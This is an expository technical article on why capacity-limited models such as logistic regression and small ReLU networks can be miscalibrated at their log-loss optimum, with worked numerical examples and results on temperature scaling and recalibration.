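# Why small or capacity-limited networks can be miscalibrated at their log-loss optimum

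## Calibration, log loss and limited model families

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30 per cent probability happen 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. Neural networks often make probability forecasts. An image classifier gives a probability to each possible label, and a language model gives one to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train most such networks by lowering log loss, a penalty based on the probability the network gave to what happened.

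The best possible predictor under log loss is calibrated. But a network of limited size cannot compute every predictor, and the best one it can compute may be miscalibrated. This depends largely on whether the same network, with different weights, could also compute corrected versions of that predictor's forecasts.

### Calibration and accuracy

In a hypothetical town, half the mornings are grey and half are clear. Rain follows a grey morning with probability 0.9 and a clear one with probability 0.1. Three forecasters forecast the chance of rain for the same 1,000 days.

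| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.90 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 |
| Informed | 0.10 | 500 | 50 | 0.10 |
| Base-rate | 0.50 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 |
| Overconfident | 0.98 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 |
| Overconfident | 0.02 | 500 | 50 | 0.10 |

Write x for the input (here the morning sky), y for the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) and f(x) for the forecast. Then f is calibrated if

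P(y = 1 | f(x) = v) = v, for every value v that f takes.

The informed forecaster meets this condition, but the overconfident one does not. Yet if each bets on rain whenever the stated chance is above one half, they have the same accuracy, with both right on 900 days out of 1,000. The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated but right on only 500 days. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that the long-run frequency of an event is always a calibrated forecast of it, but not a very informative one.

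Calibration is worth having, even though a useless forecast can have it, because it lets people act on a forecast as if it were the true probability. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) illustrates this with the decision to carry an umbrella. Suppose carrying it on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and getting wet incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain should carry the umbrella whenever that chance is at least 0.1. If the forecast is calibrated, no other way of using it beats applying the same rule to it, however crude the forecast is. This isn't guaranteed if the forecast is uncalibrated. For example, a person who carries an umbrella at any chance above 0.05 would leave it at home on the days when the overconfident forecaster predicts 0.02, although it rains on one in ten of those days.

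### Log loss and squared loss

Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.98 loses 0.02 nats if it rains and 3.91 if it stays dry. Squared loss, also called the Brier score, is (y − p)² for a forecast p and an outcome y of 0 or 1.

Suppose the event has true probability q. The expected losses from forecasting p are then:

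- Log loss: −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative below q and positive above it, so the minimum lies at p = q.
- Squared loss: q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it vanishes at p = q.

A loss is proper if forecasting the true probability minimizes its expected value, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. Both of these losses are strictly proper. Many reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. For example, the expected absolute error of a forecast p when the true probability is q is q + (1 − 2q)p. This is a straight line in p, so when q is 0.9, the best forecast is 1.

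If a predictor can choose a separate forecast for every input, it minimises a proper loss, such as log loss, by giving each x its true conditional probability, q(x) = P(y = 1 | x). That predictor is calibrated, because among the inputs with q(x) = v the event happens a fraction v of the time. The argument that minimising log loss produces calibration therefore depends heavily on being able to choose each forecast separately.

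### What log loss adds up

Log loss penalises a forecaster for being miscalibrated and for being uninformative, and the two penalties separate exactly. Sort the cases by the forecast they received, and let C be the frequency of the event within each group. Bröcker shows that the expected value of any strictly proper loss, for any finite number of possible outcomes, is the sum of a term for the gap between forecast and C and a term for the uncertainty that remains once C is known. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, call the two terms calibration error and refinement error. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, divide the refinement term once more, which for log loss gives

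expected log loss = E[KL(C ‖ f)] + I(y; x | f) + H(y | x).

KL(C ‖ f) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, C ln(C/f) + (1 − C) ln((1 − C)/(1 − f)). It measures the extra loss from forecasting f where the frequency is C, and it is zero only if the two agree. The middle term is the information about the outcome that the input holds and the forecast has thrown away. H(y | x) is the randomness left over even when the input is fully known, and no predictor can reduce it. For the three forecasters, in nats:

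| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Information lost | Irreducible | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Base-rate | 0 | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| Overconfident | 0.084 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.409 |

The grey-and-clear town is adapted from an example by Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, who use the base-rate row to show that perfect calibration can coexist with a severe loss of information. The overconfident row matters more here because it is the only miscalibrated forecast of the three, yet it has a log loss 0.284 nats lower than the calibrated base-rate forecast. Choosing between those two by log loss would therefore favor the miscalibrated one, which is the right choice if the aim is low loss.

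### Two measures of miscalibration

The KL term is one way to put a number on miscalibration. Most published measurements use another, the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average absolute difference between forecast and frequency:

ECE(f) = E[ | E[y | f(x)] − f(x) | ].

For the overconfident forecaster it is 0.08. Theoretical work often uses the smooth calibration error instead:

smCE(f) = max over η of E[ (y − f(x)) · η(f(x)) ].

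Here η ranges over functions from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] that change no faster than their argument. The smooth calibration error is the largest correlation between the errors and any such function of the forecast, and it is about 0.038 for the overconfident forecaster. Theorists prefer it to ECE because a tiny change in a predictor can change its smooth calibration error only slightly but can make its ECE jump.

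*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the jump with two equally likely inputs, the first always labelled 0 and the second always labelled 1. A predictor that gives both of them probability 1/2 has an ECE of zero. If the forecast for the first input moves to just below 1/2 and the forecast for the second to just above, the ECE rises to almost 1/2. The usual remedy is to sort forecasts into bins of equal width and compare the average forecast with the average label in each bin. Here the binned ECE is zero if the number of bins is odd and about 1/2 if it is even.

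That example is contrived, and there is some evidence that real networks rarely behave like it. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) compared binned ECE with a continuous variant on pre-trained image classifiers and found in initial experiments that the two track each other closely. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the exact ECE is an upper bound on a predictor's distance from the nearest calibrated one, so a small exact ECE means the predictor is close to calibrated, but a large one doesn't necessarily mean it is far from calibrated.

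With many classes, each forecast is a list of probabilities, and there are too many possible lists to estimate outcome frequencies for each one. Researchers often use weaker versions of calibration instead, such as checking only the probability of the top-ranked label.

### When the family is limited

A model family is the set of all predictors that an architecture of a fixed size can compute by varying its parameters. The population optimum is the member of the family with the lowest expected loss on the true data distribution. It is an idealisation, the predictor that training would return given unlimited data and a perfect optimiser.

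The population optimum for log loss is the family member whose forecasts are closest to the true conditional probabilities, as measured by average KL divergence. Gopalan and Hu point out that the same holds for any proper loss, each with its own measure of distance. But the closest member need not be calibrated. Suppose a family contains only two predictors from the weather example, the base-rate forecaster and the overconfident one. The population optimum is the overconfident forecaster, with a log loss of 0.409 nats against 0.693, even though the base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) state more generally, in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, that minimising a proper loss over a restricted family, even globally, may not give a calibrated predictor.

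The argument for calibration fails here because the network can't adjust each forecast independently. The same parameters shape the forecasts for every input, so lowering a forecast of 0.98 to 0.9 on one set of inputs may make the forecasts on others worse. The network can therefore be miscalibrated at its log-loss optimum, because correcting the miscalibration would make it worse at telling the inputs apart.

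The two-member family has no predictor that issues 0.9 wherever the overconfident forecaster issues 0.98, and 0.1 wherever that forecaster issues 0.02. Such a correction is a recalibration map, a function applied to a model's output alone. Recalibration maps often act on the logit, the number a network computes before a final function (the sigmoid for two outcomes, the softmax for more) turns it into a probability. For two outcomes, the logit of p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 3.89 for a forecast of 0.98 and 2.20 for 0.9. Dividing both of the overconfident forecaster's logits by 1.77 therefore yields the informed forecasts. Dividing all logits by one constant is called temperature scaling.

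Recalibration cannot make the base-rate forecaster distinguish between cases, since any function of a constant is also constant. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado observe that recalibration affects only the miscalibration term of the loss and cannot restore information that the forecast has lost.

A small model family can still have a calibrated log-loss optimum. For example, the family of all constant forecasts is very small, and its population optimum is the base rate, which is calibrated.

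### Small family, small sample, unfinished training

Real networks are not population optima, and a trained network can be miscalibrated for reasons unrelated to the limits of its family. Its expected loss exceeds that of the true conditional probabilities by the sum of three differences:

- **Family too small.** The population optimum itself has a higher loss than the truth. More data and longer training leave this difference where it is.
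- **Sample too small.** The member that fits the training data best is not the member that fits the population best. A network may then overfit and become too confident on new cases. More data shrinks the difference.
- **Optimiser stopped early.** Training ended, or got stuck, before it reached the member that fits the training data best. This difference can be negative, because stopping early is also a common guard against overfitting.

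Calibration can depend a good deal on when training stops. Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a modest image network, on the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and tracked both parts of its log loss on held-out images. The two parts reached their minima at different times, so neither was at its minimum when the total loss was lowest.

In their 2023 paper, Błasiok and colleagues analyse the population directly rather than a finite sample. They consider this reasonable when data are plentiful, as in training the many large language models that see each text only once. A capacity limit comes only from the model family, so it would remain even with infinite data and perfect optimisation.

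### The claim in the scikit-learn guide

Błasiok and colleagues describe a folk belief that minimising a proper loss gives calibration even within a restricted family, and they cite the user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used Python machine learning library. In version 1.1 of the guide, *Probability calibration* states that logistic regression "returns well calibrated predictions by default as it directly optimizes Log loss". The logit of a logistic regression model is a weighted sum of the input features plus a constant.

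The guide no longer makes that claim. The guide for scikit-learn 1.4.2 still said "by default", but gave a different reason, the match between log loss and the logit. The wording had softened by version 1.6, and the current guide says only that logistic regression is "more likely to return well calibrated predictions by itself". It adds that the data behind its favourable plot come from a linear mechanism, which logistic regression can represent, and that the model's penalty on large weights was suitably tuned. It also warns that a model with a lower loss may be worse calibrated but discriminate better, as in the example of the overconfident forecaster.

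The current guide does claim that logistic regression without a penalty has the "balance property", meaning that the average forecast equals the base rate. This follows from the slope of log loss with respect to a logit, which is f(x) − y. Changing the constant in logistic regression moves every logit by the same amount, so the average of f(x) − y must be zero at the optimum. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado class this condition as strictly weaker than calibration. The overconfident forecaster satisfies it, since the forecasts average 0.5 in a town where it rains on half the days, but each morning's forecast is still wrong by 0.08.

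If the true logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, logistic regression can represent the true conditional probability, so its population optimum is calibrated for the same reason as the unrestricted optimum. Otherwise, logistic regression can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

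## A log-loss optimum that is miscalibrated, worked in numbers

Błasiok and colleagues give a simple example in which logistic regression is miscalibrated even with unlimited data. It has two equally common classes and one input feature, x, which is uniform between −3 and 1 in class 0 and between −1 and 3 in class 1. The true probability of class 1, q(x), is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 1/2 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. Half of all cases fall in the middle band and a quarter on each side.

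The model is f(x) = σ(wx + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid. Błasiok and colleagues plot the best such model and call it severely miscalibrated. The numbers below come from working out the integrals for their set-up, not from their paper.

### Finding the optimum

The constant b is zero by symmetry. Replacing x with −x and swapping the class labels leaves the problem unchanged, so if (w, b) is optimal then (w, −b) is too. But log loss is strictly convex in w and b here, so it has only one minimum, and b must equal −b.

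To find w, recall that the slope of log loss with respect to the logit is f(x) − y. A small increase in w raises the logit by x times that increase, so at the optimum

E[(f(x) − y) · x] = 0.

Averaging over y and using the symmetry turns this into

∫₀¹ x (f(x) − ½) dx = ½ ∫₁³ x (1 − f(x)) dx.

The left side measures how far the forecasts exceed the truth between 0 and 1, and the right side measures how far they fall short of it between 1 and 3. A steeper curve makes the left side larger and the right side smaller. The two sides are equal at w ≈ 1.447.

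| x | True probability | Forecast at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| just below 1 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| just above 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.99 |

The results for negative x mirror these. The model is overconfident in the middle band, where it forecasts probabilities as high as 0.81 when the true probability is 0.5, and underconfident outside it.

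Because f rises steadily with x, no two inputs share a forecast. The frequency of class 1 among cases with forecast f(x) is therefore q(x), and the ECE is the average gap between f and q. Between 0 and 1, the forecast averages 0.667 and the true probability is 0.5. Between 1 and 3, the forecast averages 0.931 and the true probability is 1. Each range, together with its mirror image, holds half the cases, so the ECE is the average of 0.167 and 0.069, or 0.118.

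The expected log loss is 0.424 nats. Forecasting the true probabilities would give a loss of 0.347 nats, half of ln 2, because only the middle band is uncertain. The forecasts f(x) lose no information about x, because anyone who knew w could recover x from f(x). The whole excess of 0.078 nats is therefore miscalibration.

### The calibrated member that log loss rejects

This family does contain a calibrated predictor. When w and b are both zero, the forecast is always 0.5, the base rate. Błasiok and colleagues point out that logistic regression moves away from this constant to lower the loss, which falls from 0.693 to 0.424.

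No other member is calibrated. Once w is not zero, every x has its own forecast, so the model would have to match q(x) exactly, and a smooth curve cannot match a function with two jumps. Nor is the trouble that log loss picks a bad slope. Among the non-zero slopes with b = 0, the ECE is lowest near w = 1.46, where it is also 0.118. A slope barely above zero gives forecasts very close to 0.5, but its ECE is almost 0.25. (This is the same kind of jump in ECE as in the two-input example above.)

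In this case the log-loss optimum is closer to the truth than the constant, with an average absolute error of 0.118 against 0.25, but that isn't guaranteed either. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) constructs families of two predictors, with all forecasts between 1/4 and 3/4, in which one member has a small average absolute error ε but minimizing log loss selects the other, whose error is on the order of √ε. If forecasts can be arbitrarily close to 0 and 1, the selected member's error can stay large even as ε goes to zero. These results concern distance from the truth, not calibration, but the cause is similar. The member closest to the truth in KL divergence can be a poor choice by another measure.

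### More capacity, then worse calibration, then better

A larger family can do better on the same data. Suppose the network has a hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With two such units the network can compute the logit

a · max(0, x − 1) − a · max(0, −x − 1).

This is zero throughout the middle band, so the forecast there is exactly 0.5, and it moves away from zero with slope a outside the band. At a = 10 the log loss is 0.367 and the ECE is 0.017, and at a = 100 they are 0.349 and 0.002. No finite a matches the true probabilities exactly, so this family has no population optimum, though some members come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible log loss.

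| Family | Parameters | Lowest log loss | ECE there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant logit | 1 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Linear logit | 2 | 0.424 | 0.118 |
| Two hidden ReLU units | 7 | approaches 0.347 | approaches 0 |

Each family in the table contains the one before it, so the lowest achievable log loss cannot rise from one row to the next. Calibration error can, and here it rises from zero before falling again. The smallest model is calibrated because it gives every input the same probability, which at the optimum equals the overall frequency of class 1. The linear model correctly predicts that class 1 is more likely at larger x, but it can only fit a steady rise.

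The last row does not depend on a special choice of weights. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound relating KL divergence to absolute differences, the ECE is at most the square root of half the gap between the model's log loss and that of the true probabilities. Any member whose loss is close to 0.347 must therefore be close to calibrated.

A network with one hidden unit is still miscalibrated at its log-loss optimum, even though it can now approach calibrated forecasts that are more informative than the base rate. Its logit is flat on one side of a kink and linear on the other. The best of these calibrated forecasts is 1/3 for every x below 1 and nearly 1 above, or the mirror image, with a log loss of 0.477. But the network can also put its kink outside the range of the data and reproduce the miscalibrated linear model, which has a lower log loss of 0.424.

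### What the output layer guarantees

The condition that fixed w in the example holds for much larger networks. In most classifiers the final layer computes the logit as a weighted sum of features from the layer below, plus a constant:

g(x) = v₁h₁(x) + … + vₖhₖ(x) + b.

In logistic regression the features are the inputs themselves. In a deep network they are whatever the earlier layers compute. Suppose the weights v and the constant b are free to take any value and carry no penalty. Then at a population optimum the slope of the loss in each of them is zero:

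- For the constant b, E[f(x) − y] = 0. This is the balance property again.
- For each weight vⱼ, E[(f(x) − y) · hⱼ(x)] = 0. The errors are uncorrelated with every last-layer feature.

*More Efficient Estimation for Logistic Regression with Optimal Subsample* (2018) uses the condition on the weights, with an added weighting function, to define what a misspecified logistic regression converges to when no true coefficients exist. Both conditions require only that the output layer be the best one for the features it receives, even if the earlier layers are poor.

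Multiply each condition by its own weight, add them up, and the result is

E[(f(x) − y) · g(x)] = 0.

So the errors are also uncorrelated with the logit. Calibration requires them to be uncorrelated with every function of the forecast, but the output layer guarantees this only for the logit and for constants. In the overlapping-uniforms example, overconfidence in the middle band contributes +0.055 to the average of (f(x) − y) · x, and underconfidence outside it contributes −0.055. The average is therefore zero, even though the forecasts are miscalibrated in both regions.

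How strongly the conditions constrain the forecasts depends on the features. If some hⱼ is 1 on a group of inputs and 0 elsewhere, the average forecast in that group must equal the frequency of class 1 there. The ReLU feature max(0, x − 1) imposes a stricter condition. It is positive only where class 1 is certain, so every forecast below 1 there is too low and the errors cannot cancel. This is why the weights of the two-unit network grow without limit.

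### Why temperature scaling cannot repair it

Temperature scaling is a special case of an affine map, which replaces the logit g with ag + c. The log loss of the mapped forecasts is convex in a and c, and at a = 1 and c = 0 its slopes in a and c are E[(f(x) − y) · g(x)] and E[f(x) − y]. Both are zero at the population optimum, so no affine map of the logit can lower the log loss.

Someone who sees forecasts of 0.81 for coin tosses might try to correct them by dividing all logits by 1.5. This lowers the highest forecast in the middle band to 0.72, but it also moves the forecasts outside the band, which were already too close to 0.5, even closer to it. Log loss rises from 0.424 to 0.442, and the ECE from 0.118 to 0.128.

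A curved map does lower the log loss. Setting every forecast between 0.19 and 0.81 to 0.5 and leaving the rest unchanged lowers it to 0.383 and the ECE to 0.034. Also moving the forecasts above 0.81 to 1 and those below 0.19 to 0 gives the true probabilities. Some map must lower the loss whenever a predictor is miscalibrated, because replacing each forecast with the frequency observed at that forecast then lowers any strictly proper loss.

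The argument needs a free scale and a free constant, and most neural classifiers have both. The overconfident weather forecaster had neither, because its family had only two members and no output layer to adjust. That is why a temperature of 1.77 fully corrected its calibration even though it was the best member of its family. The argument also extends to softmax networks with many classes, where the same conditions hold for each class's logit and the best temperature is again 1.

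If temperature scaling substantially improves a trained network on new data from the same distribution, the output layer was not at its population optimum. The cause must be something else, such as a small training sample or a penalty on the weights, rather than a limited model family.

A common check in medical statistics also misses this miscalibration. Researchers fit a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's logit and look for an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The optimum for the overlapping uniforms has exactly these values, so it passes. *Calibration*, an article on medical risk models, explains that a slope below 1 suggests risk estimates that are too extreme, and a slope above 1 suggests ones that are too moderate. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, call passing this check "weak calibration", the second-lowest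 level of a hierarchy. Calibration as defined here is the next level up, which *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* calls "moderate calibration".

### Other misspecified logistic regressions

The overlapping uniforms are an artificial case, with a truth that jumps where the model can only rise smoothly. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beyond sigmoids*, describe more ordinary ways for logistic regression to go wrong. They argue that it is well calibrated only if its assumptions hold, and derive a case with one feature where they hold exactly. If the feature is normally distributed in each class, with means m₁ and m₀ and the same variance s², and the classes are equally common, then the true logit is

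((m₁ − m₀) / s²) · (x − (m₁ + m₀)/2),

which is a straight line in x. With unequal variances the true logit has a term in x² and the linear model is wrong. It may still be calibrated, though. If the classes have equal means and differ only in variance, then x is uncorrelated with the class, the best w is zero, and the model forecasts the base rate. So a wrong model doesn't always have a miscalibrated optimum.

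Kull and colleagues mainly study logistic calibration, also called Platt scaling, which recalibrates forecasts with a one-feature logistic regression. When that feature is another classifier's probability p, the corrected forecast is σ(γp + δ). No choice of γ and δ makes this equal to p at more than three values of p, so the map always harms a calibrated classifier that issues four or more different forecasts. Suppose calibrated forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The map with the lowest log loss is then about σ(5.2(p − 0.5)), which turns 0.75 into 0.79 and 1 into 0.93. The ECE rises from zero to about 0.027, even with unlimited data and the best possible γ and δ. On real data, Kull and colleagues found that logistic calibration raised the log loss of AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, from 0.041 to 0.053 on a set of satellite images.

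The obvious repair is to apply the logistic regression to the logit of p instead, since the map can then leave the forecasts alone. Kull and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a two-parameter version of their own method, beta calibration. It is an affine map of the logit, so it cannot improve a logistic regression at its population optimum. Their full method has three parameters and replaces the logit with

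a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c,

which is curved when a and b differ. Applied to logistic regression on 41 datasets, this map gave significantly lower log loss than the uncorrected forecasts. That is some evidence that logistic regression is often misspecified in a way a curve can fix, but it's not conclusive. The datasets were finite, many had only a few hundred cases, and the authors used scikit-learn's default settings, which penalise large weights. The map would also do nothing for the overlapping uniforms. The symmetry of that example forces a and b to be equal at the optimum, which makes the map affine again. A helpful map there has to be flat in the middle and steep at both ends, and beta calibration has no such shape to offer.

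A model can use the right weighted sum of the features and still be miscalibrated. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (*Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, 2022) studied data in which the true probability is the probit curve applied to a weighted sum of normally distributed features. The probit curve is the cumulative distribution function of a normal variable, and it looks much like the sigmoid but has thinner tails. They fitted logistic regression with effectively no penalty. In the limit of unlimited data, the fitted weights have the right direction, and only the shape of the curve is wrong.

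At one noise level, they calculate that the fitted model is calibrated at just one forecast above 1/2, about 0.937. Forecasts between 1/2 and 0.937 are too high and those above 0.937 are too low, as with the overlapping uniforms, but the errors are much smaller. By their formula, a forecast of 0.75 is too high by less than 0.02 and one of 0.99 is too low by about 0.005. At a higher noise level, the error at 0.75 levels off near 0.0011 as the amount of data grows. If the sigmoid is the true curve, the error instead shrinks to zero in proportion to the ratio of features to training cases, as Bai, Mei and Xiong (2021) showed in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*.

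Clarté and colleagues expect some mismatch of this kind in almost any real dataset, which would mean that logistic regression is rarely calibrated exactly, even with unlimited data. An error of 0.0011 would not affect most decisions, but predicting 0.81 for an event with a true probability of 0.5 clearly would.

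## Calibration as the absence of loss that recalibration could save

A predictor is calibrated exactly when no recalibration map would lower its log loss, so one can test for calibration by looking for such a map. In the overlapping-uniforms example, the predictor is miscalibrated and recalibrating it lowers the loss. If a model family already contains the recalibrated versions of its members, its log-loss optimum must be calibrated.

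### The exact claim

A recalibration map κ turns the forecast f(x) into a corrected forecast κ(f(x)). For any strictly proper loss, a predictor f with finite expected loss is perfectly calibrated if and only if no κ lowers that expected loss.

To prove this, let C(v) be the frequency of the event among all cases that receive the forecast v. A recalibration map κ must give this whole group the same new forecast, κ(v). Because the loss is strictly proper, C(v) gives the group a lower loss than any other single forecast. If f is calibrated, C(v) = v in every group, so no map can lower the loss. If f is miscalibrated, C(v) differs from v in groups that hold a positive share of the cases, and the map κ(v) = C(v) lowers the loss there without raising it elsewhere.

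*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) credits Foster and Vohra (1998) with proving that no map lowers the squared loss of a calibrated predictor. The same argument covers every other proper loss. One strictly proper loss is therefore enough to test calibration. If no map lowers a predictor's log loss, the predictor is calibrated, so no map lowers its squared loss either.

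Berta and colleagues show that the calibration error in the decomposition of a proper loss equals the predictor's loss minus the lowest loss achievable by applying a map to its predictions. For example, the overconfident weather forecaster's miscalibration is 0.084 nats, which is exactly how much dividing its logits by 1.77 would reduce its loss. To estimate this quantity for a real network, they fit a map on held-out data and record how much it reduces the loss. They use temperature scaling, which is quick enough to refit after every pass through the training data but detects only miscalibration that a temperature can correct. For the logistic regression optimum on the overlapping uniforms, the estimate would be zero even with unlimited data, although the true calibration error is 0.078 nats.

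### Maps that move forecasts smoothly

A real network is never exactly calibrated, so a useful version of the claim has to relate a small possible saving to a small calibration error. Błasiok and colleagues prove one for maps that move nearby forecasts by similar amounts. Such a map sends v to v + η(v), where η is one of the slowly varying functions, bounded by ±1, in the definition of smooth calibration error. The new forecast must stay between 0 and 1. The post-processing gap is the most that these maps can save in squared loss:

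gap(f) = E[(y − f(x))²] − min over η of E[(y − f(x) − η(f(x)))²].

Their Theorem 2.4 is that, for every predictor and every data distribution,

smCE(f)² ≤ gap(f) ≤ 2 smCE(f).

Both halves follow from expanding the square. Moving the forecasts by η saves

2 E[(y − f(x)) · η(f(x))] − E[η(f(x))²].

The second term can only reduce the saving, so we can drop it to get an upper bound. The expectation in the first term is a correlation between the errors and an allowed function of the forecast, so it is at most smCE(f), and the saving is at most 2 smCE(f).

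For the lower bound, let s be the smooth calibration error and let η be the function that attains it. Moving the forecasts by the full η could overshoot, so we move them by s·η. The first term is then 2s², and the second is at most s² because |η| ≤ 1, so the saving is at least s². Moving any forecast that lands outside [0, 1] back to the nearest endpoint brings it closer to the outcome, which lowers the loss further.

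A gap of 0.01 thus caps the smooth calibration error at 0.1. To bring the cap down to 0.01, the gap must be at most 0.0001. Three predictors that all have a gap of about 0.01 show how much room the theorem leaves:

| Predictor | Gap | smCE | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts 0.6 every day, and it rains on half of them | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| Forecasts 1 on 99% of days and 0 on the rest, and it rains every day | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
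| Forecasts 0.51 on wet days and 0.49 on dry ones, with half of each | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.49 |

The first predictor is slightly wrong every day and reaches the cap exactly. The second is completely wrong on a few days. The third nearly attains the upper bound, with a gap almost twice its smooth calibration error. An unrestricted map could send its forecasts to 1 and 0 and reduce the loss by 0.24, but a smooth map can hardly separate two forecasts 0.02 apart. A small post-processing gap therefore doesn't guarantee a small ECE.

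Similar theorems hold in other settings. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) relates calibration error to the loss that recalibration could save, again up to a square, for other sets of recalibration maps, including those that never reverse the order of two forecasts. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) has a version for more than two outcomes.

### Why log loss needs maps on logits

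Theorem 2.4 fails if log loss simply replaces squared loss. Suppose two inputs are equally likely, and the event has probability 0.01 on the first and 0.99 on the second. The predictor instead gives it probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 1 − 10⁻¹². The smooth calibration error is only 0.005, so the upper bound would limit the saving to 0.01, but moving the forecasts to 0.01 and 0.99 saves 0.22 nats. Forecasts even closer to 0 and 1 would make the possible saving arbitrarily large, with almost no change in the smooth calibration error.

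Błasiok and colleagues therefore apply the map to the logit, g(x), and limit how far it can move. The new logit is g + h(g), where h changes no faster than g and stays between −4 and 4. The "dual" post-processing gap is the most that such a map can save in log loss. It goes with a dual smooth calibration error,

dual smCE = max over η of E[(y − f(x)) · η(g(x))],

where η now takes values between −1 and 1 and changes at most a quarter as fast as the logit. Their Corollary 2.7 is that

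2 (dual smCE)² ≤ dual gap ≤ 4 (dual smCE).

The proof follows the one for squared loss. As a function of the logit g, log loss is ln(1 + e^g) − yg. Its first derivative is f − y, and its second derivative is f(1 − f), which is at most 1/4. Adding h(g) to the logit therefore saves at most E[(y − f)·h(g)] and at least E[(y − f)·h(g)] − E[h(g)²]/8. The upper bound follows because h/4 is one of the allowed functions η. For the lower bound, let d be the dual smooth calibration error, take the η that attains it, and set h = 4d·η. This saves at least 4d² − 2d² = 2d².

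The dual error is never smaller than the ordinary smooth calibration error, because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so every allowed function of the forecast is also an allowed function of the logit. If logit maps can save only 0.01 nats, both errors are at most 0.071. In the two-input example, the logits are about −27.6 and 27.6. Moving each by 4 towards zero saves 0.04 nats, which is four times the dual error of 0.01, so the upper bound is nearly tight.

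The limit on how fast the map can change matters even for bounded losses. Gopalan and Stavropoulos show that, for some bounded proper loss, a predictor can have a smooth calibration error arbitrarily close to zero and still have an expected loss of 1 that an unrestricted map would reduce to 0. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.51 on every dry day and 0.49 on every wet one. Someone who bets on rain whenever the forecast exceeds one half loses every bet, and would win every bet by doing the opposite. Yet the smooth calibration error is only about 0.005.

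The overlapping uniforms are a milder case of the same problem. The ideal map there jumps from 0.5 to 1 at a forecast of 0.81, which no allowed h can do. Working out the integrals for this case shows that the best allowed map sets the logit to zero for x between −0.62 and 0.62 and doubles its slope outside that range. This map saves 0.042 of the 0.078 nats.

The dual smooth calibration error in this example is only 0.018, although the ECE is 0.118. Forecasts just below 0.81 are too high and those just above it are too low, and a slowly varying function cannot separate the two groups. Gopalan and colleagues recall that smooth calibration error is within a factor of two of a predictor's "lower distance to calibration". This is the distance to the nearest calibrated predictor in the most favourable setting that would produce the same forecasts and outcomes. By this standard, the optimum that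 Błasiok and colleagues call severely miscalibrated is fairly close to calibrated.

### Families that contain their own corrections

A model family is closed under recalibration if applying any allowed map to any member gives another member. If such a family has a population optimum, that optimum must be calibrated. No allowed map can lower its loss, because the result would also be in the family, and the optimum already has the lowest loss there. Smooth maps are enough for this argument, since a gap of exactly zero means a smooth calibration error of zero, and only calibrated predictors have that.

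Decision trees are closed under recalibration. A tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, and gives each leaf one forecast. Recalibration changes only these forecasts, so it produces another tree of the same shape. At the optimum, each leaf's forecast is the frequency of the event in that leaf. Closure guarantees calibration at the optimum but doesn't guarantee a low loss. On the overlapping uniforms, the best tree with a single split makes calibrated forecasts of 1/3 and 1, but its log loss is higher than that of the miscalibrated logistic regression.

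A family doesn't have to be large to be closed. The family of all constant forecasts is also closed, because applying any map to a constant forecast gives another constant forecast.

Only affine maps of the logit turn every logistic regression into another logistic regression, so temperature scaling, which is affine, could not improve the fitted model on the overlapping uniforms, but a curved map could. The same applies to any network whose output layer has free weights and a free constant, unless its earlier layers can represent the curved maps.

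Deep networks are nearly closed under recalibration because they can be made deeper. A recalibration map is a function of one number, the logit, and a few extra layers after the logit can approximate it well without using the input again or learning new features. But the corrected network is deeper than the original, so the family of networks of a fixed depth isn't closed in general.

It may still be nearly closed in effect. Suppose a larger family contains every smooth correction of the smaller family's optimum. Each corrected predictor then has a loss at least as high as the lowest loss in the larger family, so

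gap of the smaller family's optimum ≤ lowest loss in the smaller family − lowest loss in the larger one.

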